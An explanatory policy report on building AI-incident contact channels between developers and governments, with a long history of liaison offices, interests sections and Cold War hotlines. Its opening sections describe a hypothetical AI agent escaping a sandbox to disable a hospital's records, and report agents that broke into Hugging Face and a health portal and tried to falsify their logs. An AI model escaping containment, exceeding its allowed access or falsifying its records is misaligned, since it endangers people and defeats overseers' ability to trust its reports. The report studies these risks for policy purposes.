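# Contact channels between AI developers and governments before binding agreements exist

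## What a contact channel is and why AI needs one before a treaty

A contact channel is any established way for two parties to pass information to each other, whether or not they have a legal duty to use it. Rival governments have kept such channels for decades, including emergency telephone links, small offices in each other's capitals, and private meetings of experts. AI has added a new kind of party, the developer, which is a company that builds the most capable AI models. A developer often knows more than any government about what its systems have just done, and those systems can cause harm in countries where the company has no office. An event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside the authority people gave it, is usually called an AI incident, though governments and companies define the term differently.

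### The hospital case

Suppose a developer in country A is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Staff have given the agent a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, an environment with no connection to the internet. The agent finds a way out, enters the network of a hospital in country B and disables the patient records system, so the hospital turns ambulances away.

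The case is fictional, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, gave nearly the same example to explain what a US–China link for AI incidents would be for. He was speaking to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. By then, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into a software platform and, according to Australia, a government health data portal.

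The hospital's technicians learn of it first, but they know only that they can't reach the records. Some hours later, B's cybersecurity agency may trace the traffic to servers in A. The developer may still suspect nothing, because it watches an agent most closely inside the sandbox, and this one has left. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, Hugging Face reported the attack and OpenAI disclosed its part only days later, as Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* recounts.

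At this point, B's officials can see only a skilled intrusion from a foreign country. It could have come from an accident, a criminal who had rented the developer's model, or A's intelligence service. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, but the two look alike from inside the hospital's network. The developer has the records needed to tell them apart: the task that staff gave the agent, the sandbox settings, and the log of each step. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

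The explanation therefore has to get from an engineer in A to a hospital in B, and it can be stopped at any step. The engineer may know that an agent has escaped but not where it went. The developer's lawyers may advise silence, because an admission could lead to lawsuits. If the company does tell its own government, the official it reaches may have no counterpart in B, or may withhold the report because it reveals what the model can do. B's foreign ministry may not answer the call. If a diplomat there does answer and believes A's officials, he must still find the people restoring the hospital's machines.

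### Three pairings

The message can take more than one route, because the case has three parties: a developer and two governments.

Government-to-government contact has the longest history and the most equipment, but little of that equipment suits the hospital case. In mid-2026, Karson and Koh found in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing US–China hotlines (dedicated links for urgent messages between named contacts) lacked people who could judge a technical report, and that the line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

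A developer usually communicates with its own government through a state testing body, a government unit that evaluates AI models. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the UK has the AI Security Institute. Karson and Koh describe CAISI as the US government's main point of contact with the leading developers, several of which have agreed to let it evaluate models before release.

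Contact between a developer and a foreign government is the shortest route to the hospital, but the most unusual in law. Only states and other subjects of international law may send and receive envoys, and only by mutual consent. A company has no such standing, and even the looser forms of international agreement exclude it. In June 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law, settled on a provisional definition of a non-legally binding international agreement. The committee's chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) that the participants are states, including their ministries, agencies and cities, and international organisations. The committee deleted the words "other entities" because readers could take them to include private entities. A testing body in A could therefore sign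 such an agreement with a testing body in B, but the developer could not.

That text does not forbid a company from calling a foreign ministry. But the caller is a private foreigner who has just admitted to breaking into a hospital. B's officials have no protocol for such a call and may well refer it to the police. A's officials may learn that their leading company has been briefing another government.

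### Recognition, treaties and duties to report

When people remark that two sides have "no formal relationship", they may mean any of several gaps, and the remedies differ.

Recognition is one government's formal acceptance of another as a state or as a state's lawful government. It is separate from diplomatic relations, and a government may recognise another without keeping an embassy there. Governments have often used a reduced-status office, a standing mission ranked below an embassy, where recognition or relations are missing. The United States and China recognise each other and exchange ambassadors, so neither recognition nor diplomatic relations is what they lack on AI.

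Governments have no treaty on the subject, but they can use a non-binding arrangement instead, which is a written or spoken understanding that creates no legal obligation. The Commission's committee limited its own definition to written texts and required that the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, a guide for the US Congress, such instruments may still create moral and political incentives to comply, and they sometimes set out the terms of a later binding agreement.

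A treaty could fail at the start if a country's own law doesn't require AI developers to report accidents. Countries A and B might agree to warn each other of every AI accident, but B would still hear nothing if no law required the developer to tell A's government. The United States is close to that position. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. Two federal bills have stalled in Congress. China's government has broad power over technology companies but has split oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and others.

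Specialists disagree about how much this should delay a channel between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness at which one side should tell the other. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak but would start anyway, because building a channel also takes time. The hospital case supports their view up to a point. A telephone number is easy to set up, and a developer that comes forward unprompted gives A's officials something to pass on, but a channel that depends on voluntary reports will miss the company with the most to hide.

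### Why before a treaty

The main argument for early contact is timing. Chan told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, also thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term. But AI agents have already left their sandboxes, and somebody has to be able to explain the next intrusion as soon as it happens, with or without a treaty.

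Incident notices also require less of rivals than most other forms of cooperation. A notice is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes one side's conduct easier for the other to understand without limiting its capabilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the problem of helping a rival with AI safety to that of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had an interest in safer Soviet weapons and has one in safer Chinese AI, but technical help with safety can also advance a rival's capabilities. RAND therefore considers incident reporting or risk management protocols a safer subject than technical work. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also lists confidence-building measures on AI-enabled cyber incidents among possible early areas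 of joint work.

Sceptics answer that talk can replace commitments. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, sets out their argument and concedes part of it, that either government may want to meet and do nothing, to look responsible or to hold off binding rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that non-binding instruments have multiplied while binding agreements have declined. This trend fits the sceptics' account, but it fits equally well if treaties became harder to conclude and governments settled for non-binding instruments.

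### The steps of contact

Contact can begin with as little as a press release and end in a legal obligation. The steps below are ordered from least to most commitment.

| Step | What it would mean in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Public statement | The developer or A's government announces the accident, and B's officials read it along with everyone else |
| Unofficial talks | Experts from A and B have met before and know whom to ring |
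| Case-by-case notice | A's officials tell B about this intrusion and promise nothing about the next |
| Named contact point | Each side has given the other a number that somebody answers at night |
| Scheduled dialogue | Officials go through the incident at their next regular meeting |
| Standing office or embedded staff | B's liaison officer in A, or a government evaluator working inside the developer, can ask questions in person |
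| Binding duty | A law or treaty obliges the developer or A's government to report within a set time |

Graduated contact starts small, and the parties widen, narrow or suspend it step by step. Much of it is selective sharing, in which they exchange limited information case by case before agreeing on what each must disclose. Greater commitment does not always make contact faster. For the hospital, a phone number that someone answers at night is more useful than a dialogue that meets twice a year.

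Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 2 talks are between outside experts only, such as academics and retired officials. Track 1.5 talks bring serving officials together with outside experts. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the officials attend in an unofficial capacity, which lets them go beyond their governments' talking points. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives as an example a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. Both organisations cite the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 talks and ended as Track 1. Agreements among experts don't commit governments, so USIP looks for a working link to policy, such as confidential briefings or memos to officials. In an emergency, these talks help indirectly, because people who met at them may trust each other's word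 on the telephone.

Real cases skip steps and go backwards. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security institute have run Track 2 talks on AI since 2019, which helped prepare an official US–China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The governments then let the official talks lapse while the experts kept meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. A scheduled dialogue can also come before a working contact point. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but their direct line for serious incidents was still being built in November (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). Some designs combine several steps from the outset. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk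 and Incident Dialogue* would place shared definitions, routine exchanges, notification procedures and reviews after an incident under one coordinating group.

### Five questions to ask of any channel

Staffing a contact channel is difficult because diplomats who can speak for a government may not understand a server log, and engineers who understand the log can't speak for a government. Triolo expects the work would need dedicated technical staff.

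**What triggers a message?** Stephen Wu, an investor, asked AFP whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Karson and Koh propose defining it as a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Chan's example, the closure of one hospital, might not require a response that large.

Karson and Koh would have the parties send only technical facts through the channel and handle disputes over attribution elsewhere. The two are hard to separate here because B most wants to know whose agent it was, which is itself a question of attribution.

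Sender protection is the receiver's promise not to publish a report or use it against the sender. The sending country's government will worry about exposing its best model, and the developer will worry about prosecution.

If a head of state or a defence ministry can suspend the channel during an unrelated dispute, it may be closed when an AI accident happens.

### Five conditions said to favour contact

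People who have run or studied such channels often give the same reasons why some grow and others shut down, and each reason can be tested against the record.

A recent shared scare is supposed to make rivals willing to talk. Karson and Koh argue that when both governments feel roughly the same danger, neither can demand concessions from the other in return for taking part. They see signs of this in 2026, after the developer Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model whose release alarmed officials in Washington and experts in China. Much of this argument depends on both sides feeling the danger. In the hospital case, B has been frightened, but A has so far only been embarrassed.

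A leader's approval, which Kimmel calls "top-cover", gives officials political protection when they talk to a rival. That approval may be necessary and still produce very little. Kimmel reports that few details were available about the AI dialogue the two presidents announced in May 2026, even as their September summit approached.

A channel kept separate from other disputes should stay open when relations worsen. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Karson and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should host an AI channel because military ones are more exposed to political shocks, but the suspended climate talks were civilian.

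Triolo thinks an incident channel's durability would depend on protecting senders. If he is right, reports will probably stop after a receiver leaks one or punishes its sender. The drawback of this protection is that the hospital's patients may never learn who shut it down.

Finally, the sender must be able to know what happened. Lee and Hedlin consider this the more urgent problem, because developers in both countries do not currently supply the information that a channel would carry. Governments are also poorly placed to find it themselves. By Lee and Hedlin's figures, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, yet the US testing body has $15 million a year and the British one has almost $90 million. More money would not entirely solve the problem, because agents may falsify their logs, as those that attacked Hugging Face tried to do, according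 to reporting that VOA cites. A government that relied on such a log could tell B in good faith that the agent did not belong to its developer, and B's investigators would later find that it did.

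## Offices without full diplomatic status, 1955 to 2021

A government with an embassy in a rival's capital has staff there who can explain an accident in person, send coded reports home and claim legal protection. Governments that don't recognise each other, or that have broken off relations, have no such embassies, but they still need to bring prisoners home and explain crises. Since the 1950s they have used intermediaries, lower-ranking offices and, in Taiwan's case, a private corporation.

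### What the law allows

In 1961, 81 states met in Vienna to negotiate the treaty that sets the basic rules. Its central provisions had already been stable for over 200 years, according to the United Nations' background note *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* forbids a host to enter a mission's premises, open its diplomatic bag or arrest its diplomats, and requires the host to let the mission send coded messages. In return, the host may expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason.

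When two states break relations, Article 45 obliges the host to protect the empty embassy and its archives, even in armed conflict. The departing state may entrust the building and its interests to a third state that the host accepts. Under Article 46, a state with no mission in the host country may ask another state to look after its interests there temporarily, with the host's prior consent.

Diplomats call the third state a protecting power. *Talking to the Bearded Man* (Fischer, 2010), a history of Swiss diplomacy in Cuba, describes a protecting power's task as maintaining an "indispensable minimum of contact". Switzerland has done this work the longest. During the Second World War it held over 200 mandates and represented 35 countries at once.

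The Convention contains no article on liaison offices. Governments that wanted one had to invent its terms, including whether the staff would have immunity.

### Washington and Beijing, 1955 to 1979

After the Communist victory in 1949, the United States continued to recognise the Nationalists, who had retreated to Taiwan, as the government of China. But it had reason to talk to Beijing about prisoners. According to the Wilson Center, China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and the United States was preventing roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from going home. Consular officials from the two sides discussed these cases in Geneva in 1954.

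The following year, after fighting over islands in the Taiwan Strait, Washington proposed raising the talks to ambassadors. According to historians at the U.S. State Department, it sent the proposal through the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks*, India also mediated. Neither side had to open an office, because each used an ambassador it had already posted elsewhere. U. Alexis Johnson was the U.S. ambassador to Czechoslovakia, and Wang Bingnan was the Chinese ambassador to Poland. Both had discussed the prisoners in Geneva in 1954, before the consular officials took over.

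The ambassadorial talks opened on 1 August 1955, a day after China released eleven captured American airmen. By 10 September Johnson and Wang had agreed on an announcement about the return of civilians. They then spent months negotiating a mutual promise not to use force, and later discussed trade and exchanges of journalists, but reached no agreement on any of these. Meetings fell from two or three a week to one a month. In late 1957 Washington moved Johnson to Bangkok and proposed continuing the talks with a lower-ranking diplomat. China refused, and the talks stopped for about nine months.

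The talks resumed in Warsaw in September 1958, a few weeks after China began shelling Nationalist-held islands, and ran until February 1970, for 136 meetings in all. The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) argues that they were valuable partly because the State Department had to study Chinese policy to write its negotiators' instructions. The gap of 1957–58 is better evidence that the talks mattered, because both governments reopened the channel after a crisis broke out, although this doesn't prove that the meetings calmed the crisis.

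The liaison offices followed President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, went to Beijing in February 1973 expecting at most an American trade or liaison office there. Premier Zhou Enlai also asked for a Chinese office in Washington, although China had consistently refused to keep a significant mission in a capital that hosted an ambassador from Taiwan. Kissinger told Nixon in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the ageing Chinese leaders wanted to make the relationship permanent while they still controlled policy. He had also privately promised Zhou that the United States would withdraw forces from Taiwan and establish full relations by mid-1976.

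Kissinger expected the liaison offices to be "closely equivalent to Embassies in everything but name", possibly with heads of ambassadorial rank. *Brief Highlights of New York Meeting* (Lord, 1973) records the terms for the Chinese office, which would fly the national flag but stay out of the diplomatic corps and avoid any function that involved the Nationalists. No treaty gave its staff immunity, so in April 1973 Congress authorised the president to grant it (*Liaison Office of the People's Republic of China*, reproduced by Justia, 2018). Nixon's *Executive Order 11771* (1974) extended the same privileges as accredited missions had. He did not sign it until March 1974, but backdated it to the previous April.

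The American office in Beijing remained small. In *Diplomats, Firecrackers, and a Checker Cab*, Don Hausrath, who travelled there from Hong Kong in the late 1970s, recalled a "tiny diplomatic enclave". George H. W. Bush, the future president, ran the office for fourteen months, according to the Meridian International Center's note on his family's 1975 Christmas card. In Washington, technical questions went to the State Department, while Lord wrote that substantive ones should go first to the White House. *Meeting with PRC Liaison Office Chief Huang Chen* (Kissinger, 1973) shows that Kissinger arranged for Nixon to brief the head of the Chinese office in California after Nixon's meetings with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the summer of 1973.

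State Department historians call the offices the most concrete achievement of 1973 to 1976, when conversations between leaders generally took the place of a more developed relationship. Opening the offices clearly required a leader's approval, but they stayed open after Nixon resigned in 1974, Zhou and Mao Zedong died in 1976, and the two governments missed Kissinger's date. They became embassies on 1 March 1979, two months after Washington recognised Beijing.

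### Havana and Washington, 1961 to 2015

In January 1961 Fidel Castro called the American embassy a "nest of spies" and demanded that it cut its staff to eleven. The United States broke off relations the next day and asked Switzerland to represent its interests in Cuba. The Swiss embassy there had only an ambassador and a first secretary, so Switzerland sent a team of nine. Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington.

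Much of the work was routine, such as visiting American prisoners and passing notes, but the Swiss became negotiators because of aircraft hijackings. Hijackers made 27 attempts to divert American and Latin American planes to Cuba in 1968 and 56 in 1969. At first, the Swiss asked only for the return of the aircraft, crew and passengers after each incident. At the end of 1968 they delivered an American note proposing that Cuba return the hijackers too. Cuba's foreign minister gave the Swiss ambassador, Alfred Fischli, a non-committal reply, and Fischli then began explaining each government's position to the other.

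Cuba passed its own law against hijacking in September 1969, but the talks stalled over its demand that any agreement also cover people who had left the island illegally and attacks by exile groups. More hijackings in late 1972, by people who were plainly criminals, led Cuba to resume the talks. The two governments reached an agreement on 15 February 1973, and hijackings to Cuba practically stopped. Fischer wonders whether an ambassador closer to Castro could have secured the agreement sooner. He calls this speculative, since it rests on one Austrian document, and Swiss files on the mandate were still restricted when he wrote.

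Relying on a third country had drawbacks. An earlier Swiss ambassador, Emil Stadelhofer, had used his friendship with Castro to act independently, which sometimes irritated the State Department. A senior Swiss official reminded the Americans that the embassy was "not a branch office" of theirs. The mandate also drew the Swiss into disputes that were not their own. In May 1970, after Cuban exiles had sunk two fishing boats and seized their crews, demonstrators trapped Swiss officials in the former American embassy for three days and blocked food and medical help.

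In 1977 the two governments replaced most of this work with interests sections, offices that a country's own diplomats run under the flag of a protecting power. The idea came up during negotiations on fishing and maritime boundaries, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Opening of interests sections*. American diplomats would return to their old building as staff assigned to the Swiss embassy, with their own codes and couriers, according to an American note to Switzerland that Dodis published as *Note der Botschaft der USA in Bern an das Politische Departement* (2022). The Cubans also insisted that nobody enter without the consent of the section's head. The Americans thought the right to codes and couriers already implied this, but agreed, provided the Swiss did too.

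The sections worked under restrictions that an embassy in a friendly capital would not face. Translating Cuba's *US Limits the Movements of Cuban Diplomats on Its Territory* reports that for years the Cubans needed permission to travel more than 50 miles outside Washington, and the Americans in Havana faced a similar limit. Both governments relaxed these limits from 2013.

The U.S. and Cuban interests sections lasted almost 38 years. The U.S. State Department's *Diplomatic and consular relations* (2015) records the exchange of notes that ended the agreement on 20 July 2015, when the sections became embassies. After diplomats in Havana suffered unexplained injuries, the State Department cut its embassy staff there by about two-thirds, according to a Congressional Research Service report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. By April 2018 the embassy, despite its higher rank, had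 one consular officer and far fewer staff than the interests section had employed, the Miami Herald (2018) reported.

### A corporation in Taipei

When the United States recognised the People's Republic of China on 1 January 1979, it ended formal relations with Taiwan but still needed to issue visas, sell arms and pass messages there. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed that spring, directs the US government to deal with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation registered in the District of Columbia. Taiwan set up a counterpart, now called the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office.

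Under the Taiwan Relations Act, officials could leave US government service to work for the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and reclaim their jobs afterwards. AIT could therefore employ experienced diplomats who were formally private citizens. Its staff provide consular services and carry political messages. The Act also applies American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments to Taiwan, and lets the president grant the Taiwanese office the immunities it needs if AIT receives the same in Taipei. A 1980 agreement between the two organisations protected their staff for acts within their authorised functions, which is less protection than diplomats receive.

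Beijing objected to the Act but kept the relations it had just established with Washington. AIT stayed open through China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. Its status as a private body probably helped, because Washington could keep calling the relationship unofficial even though everyone involved knew that AIT's staff represented the US government. Congress had also given the office a budget and a legal mandate, so an American president who wanted to close it would have had to deal with Congress.

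### Pyongyang, Kaesong and Vilnius

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals once experts had settled consular and technical questions. This was part of the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its nuclear reactors in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The experts discussed buildings in both cities and how American diplomats would travel. The Americans wanted to bring people and supplies across the border from South Korea, but North Korea's military resisted. In December 1994, North Korean forces shot down an American helicopter that had strayed over the border, and by the end of 1995 Pyongyang had dropped the plan for the offices.

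The Chinese and American offices had opened within three months of the agreement to create them, but China had wanted American help against the Soviet Union. North Korea's military may not have wanted American diplomats in Pyongyang at all, so the offices planned in 1994 might not have opened even if the negotiators had settled the travel arrangements before announcing anything. Contact continued without the offices, through North Korea's mission to the United Nations in New York and through Sweden, which has looked after American interests in Pyongyang since 1995.

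The two Koreas opened an office at Kaesong, just north of their border, in September 2018. South Korean officials worked on the second floor and North Koreans on the fourth, with a conference room between them, and the heads of the two teams were meant to meet every week. In March 2019, weeks after a summit between the American and North Korean leaders collapsed in Hanoi, the North withdrew its staff, then sent some back three days later. Staff left the building in January 2020 because of the pandemic. That June, North Korea protested against leaflets that defectors were sending over the border, stopped answering its telephone lines to the South, and on the 16th blew up the building.

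Nothing that happened inside the office caused either break. The office was also legally weak, because the two Koreas had agreed in 1991 that their relationship was a special one and not between states, which made the Vienna Convention's protections hard to invoke. South Korea, which had paid to refurbish the building, sued the North for damages in a Seoul court in 2023, with little prospect of collecting.

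An office can work and its host can still lose another channel because of it, as happened to Lithuania. Most of Taiwan's offices in countries that don't recognise it have "Taipei" in their names, which Beijing tolerates because the word refers to a city. Lithuania allowed one called the Taiwanese Representative Office. China recalled its ambassador in August 2021 and downgraded relations to the level of chargé d'affaires in November, three days after the office opened. In December Lithuania withdrew its remaining diplomats from Beijing, unsure of their legal status after China told them to hand in their identity cards. Lithuanian exporters reported that Chinese customs was blocking their goods.

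The Vilnius office stayed open. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said in January 2022 that the name had been a mistake but defended the decision to have an office.

### The offices compared

| Arrangement | Staff | Typical business | Protection | What stopped it or could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China ambassadorial talks | Ambassadors posted elsewhere | Prisoners, then Taiwan and trade | Their rank in the countries that had accredited them | A dispute over rank |
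| Liaison offices, 1973 | Career diplomats and political appointees | Briefings on the Soviet Union, visits, trade | For the Chinese, a US statute and order | Either government |
| Swiss mandate in Cuba | Swiss diplomats | Prisoners, hijackings | Vienna Convention | Cuba or Switzerland withdrawing consent |
| Interests sections, 1977 | Each country's own diplomats | Visas, administration, political messages | Protecting power's flag, own codes and couriers | Either government or the protecting power |
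| AIT | Officials on leave | Visas, arms sales, political messages | US law and a reciprocal agreement | Congress or Taiwan |
| US–North Korea offices, 1994 | None posted | Consular work planned | Not settled | Talks on travel and supplies |
| Kaesong | Officials of both Koreas | Joint projects, daily calls | Bilateral promises | North Korea |
| Taiwanese office in Vilnius | Taiwanese officials | Trade, culture, consular work | Lithuania's consent | Lithuania; China could only punish it |

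None of these arrangements had a notification threshold for accidents. Staff passed a message when their government chose to send one or when an event such as a hijacking made it necessary. Most also did not promise senders the protection an AI developer would want. Codes and sealed bags kept messages from being read in transit, but the receiving government could publish them or use them in an argument.

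### What scholars have concluded

G. R. Berridge's *Talking to the Enemy* (1994) catalogues the methods that states without diplomatic relations have used to communicate, including intermediaries, special envoys, meetings at state funerals, interests sections and what he calls disguised embassies. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is the best-known disguised embassy. Berridge's approach is historical, so the book shows what governments have tried but is a poor guide to how often each method works.

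Later writers studied breakaway territories. In *Engagement without Recognition* (2010), Alexander Cooley and Lincoln Mitchell argued that Western governments had made Abkhazia, which had broken away from Georgia, more dependent on Russia by isolating it. They proposed regular contact combined with an explicit refusal to recognise it. Their proposal covered one region, and they had few results to cite. James Ker-Lindsay, in a 2015 article with the same main title, asked how far such contact could go. He argued that recognition depends on a government's intention, so officials can do a great deal with a contested state as long as they make clear that they don't mean to recognise it.

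Lithuania's government maintained that it had not recognised Taiwan. That was correct on Ker-Lindsay's reasoning, which makes recognition a matter of intention, but Beijing treated the name of Taiwan's office in Lithuania as a breach in itself. Intention may settle the legal question without determining how an offended third government will respond.

Tara Maller's *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010) argues that when the United States closes missions or refuses to talk, it loses information, a way to explain its demands, and influence over the other government. But governments tend to close embassies where relations are already worst, so the problems that led to a closure may also explain why the country becomes harder to understand and influence afterward.

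A bigger weakness of the whole literature is that none of these works starts from a list of every office that governments proposed, including those refused, which a fair test would require. Offices that survived for decades left archives, memoirs and former staff to interview, whereas an office that never opened left a few negotiating records, and a proposal that one side rejected in private may have left nothing public. The cases studied can therefore show that contact without recognition is possible, but not how likely a new attempt is to succeed.

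### What a company could borrow

Nobody can recognise a developer as a state, so a government that talks to one avoids the quarrels over status that surround Taiwan. But a developer's engineers have much less protection than diplomats. A host government can expel a diplomat if it dislikes what he says, but it can't arrest him, search his office or make him testify. It could do all of this to a developer's engineer on its territory. The voluntary testing agreements that some developers have signed with state testing bodies give engineers somebody to call, but they confer no immunity.

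American law gave the staff of the Chinese liaison office in Washington their immunity, which suggests a partial remedy. B could pass a law that bars prosecutors from using an incident report against the foreign developer that sent it. This would not require a treaty or treat the company as a state. The company would still be in a weaker position than the Chinese office was, because China hosted American diplomats and could retaliate against them if its own staff were mistreated.

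The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is a less useful model for AI developers than its private form suggests. Its staff could speak for Washington because Congress assigned their work and the government supplied them, whereas a developer's engineer has no such mandate.

A protecting power comes closer to what the hospital needs. A testing body in a third country, acceptable to both governments, could receive the developer's report and pass it to B, much as the Swiss delivered notes about hijacked aircraft. It would have to work far faster than that channel did, since Cuba's first answer to the American note of December 1968 took about seven weeks.

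## Hotlines and accident notices between rivals, 1963 to 2024

Liaison offices and interests sections passed messages whenever their governments chose to send them. From 1963, rivals also set up channels for the narrower purpose of explaining an event before the other side mistook it for an attack. Several of these arrangements created legal obligations, including one titled a memorandum, although people often take them for informal understandings. What they required differed widely.

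| Channel | Legal form | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Binding | Keep the line working and deliver messages to the leader |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Binding | Tell the other side at once about certain accidents |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | Follow rules for ships and aircraft, and meet every year |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Binding, open to all states | Notify any state that a nuclear accident may affect |
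| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Binding | Carry notices that other agreements require, and others by choice |
| US–China maritime consultations, 1998 | Binding | Meet every year on an agreed agenda |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Agreement between defence ministries | Hold calls by arrangement |
| US–Russia cyber measures, 2013 | Non-binding | Send notices and questions about cyber incidents |
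| US–China cyber arrangement, 2015 | Non-binding | Answer requests for help with cybercrime |
| Computer emergency teams | Membership rules and memoranda | Share warnings by choice |

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

In 1958 the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how much the two leaders needed such a link.

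The following June, diplomats in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link. It requires each government to keep the link running on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It doesn't require either government to send or answer messages. The United States had argued that there was no need to list the situations that would justify using the link.

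The hotline was a teleprinter, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each supplied the other with machines to print its alphabet. The two embassies delivered the tapes for decoding messages, so the link depended on ordinary diplomatic relations. According to Simon and Simon, the negotiators preferred writing because a telephone call could lead to outbursts, mistranslations and hasty decisions.

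The first crisis message arrived on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the message, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. President Lyndon Johnson replied within an hour. They exchanged 19 messages in six days, and the line also carried a telegram from the US secretary of state.

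The hotline was most useful for explaining an accident on 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

Negotiating over the hotline went badly. On 6 June, Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had decided on its terms. By then the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had deadlocked over the same terms. Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the ambassadors had begun meeting again, and the Soviet ambassador heard its contents from his American counterpart.

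On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. The Americans replied without making a threat, and the fighting ended that day. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out informally how Washington would react to an intervention, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a fast line can deprive leaders of information that slower channels would have brought them. Their evidence comes from one of eleven known Cold War episodes in which a leader used the hotline, because the messages from the other ten are not readily available to scholars.

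### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The hotline did not require either leader to use it. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, American and Soviet negotiators set up one working group to improve the hotline and another to decide what the two governments should have to report.

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only when the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. For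 other unexplained nuclear incidents, a party "may" inform the other or ask for information, but need not.

Each government decides for itself whether an event has reached that threshold, and each has reasons to decide that it has not. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts that one officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. The 1971 agreement arguably required Moscow to tell Washington, but doing so would have meant admitting that its satellites were unreliable, and the episode became public only in the 1990s. The United States was not much more forthcoming. In November 1979, a training tape caused American computers to give false warnings of a Soviet attack, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain after the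 press had reported it.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other in the 1960s. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks. Two months later, a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes over the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions because they treated the matter as practical and kept politics out of it.

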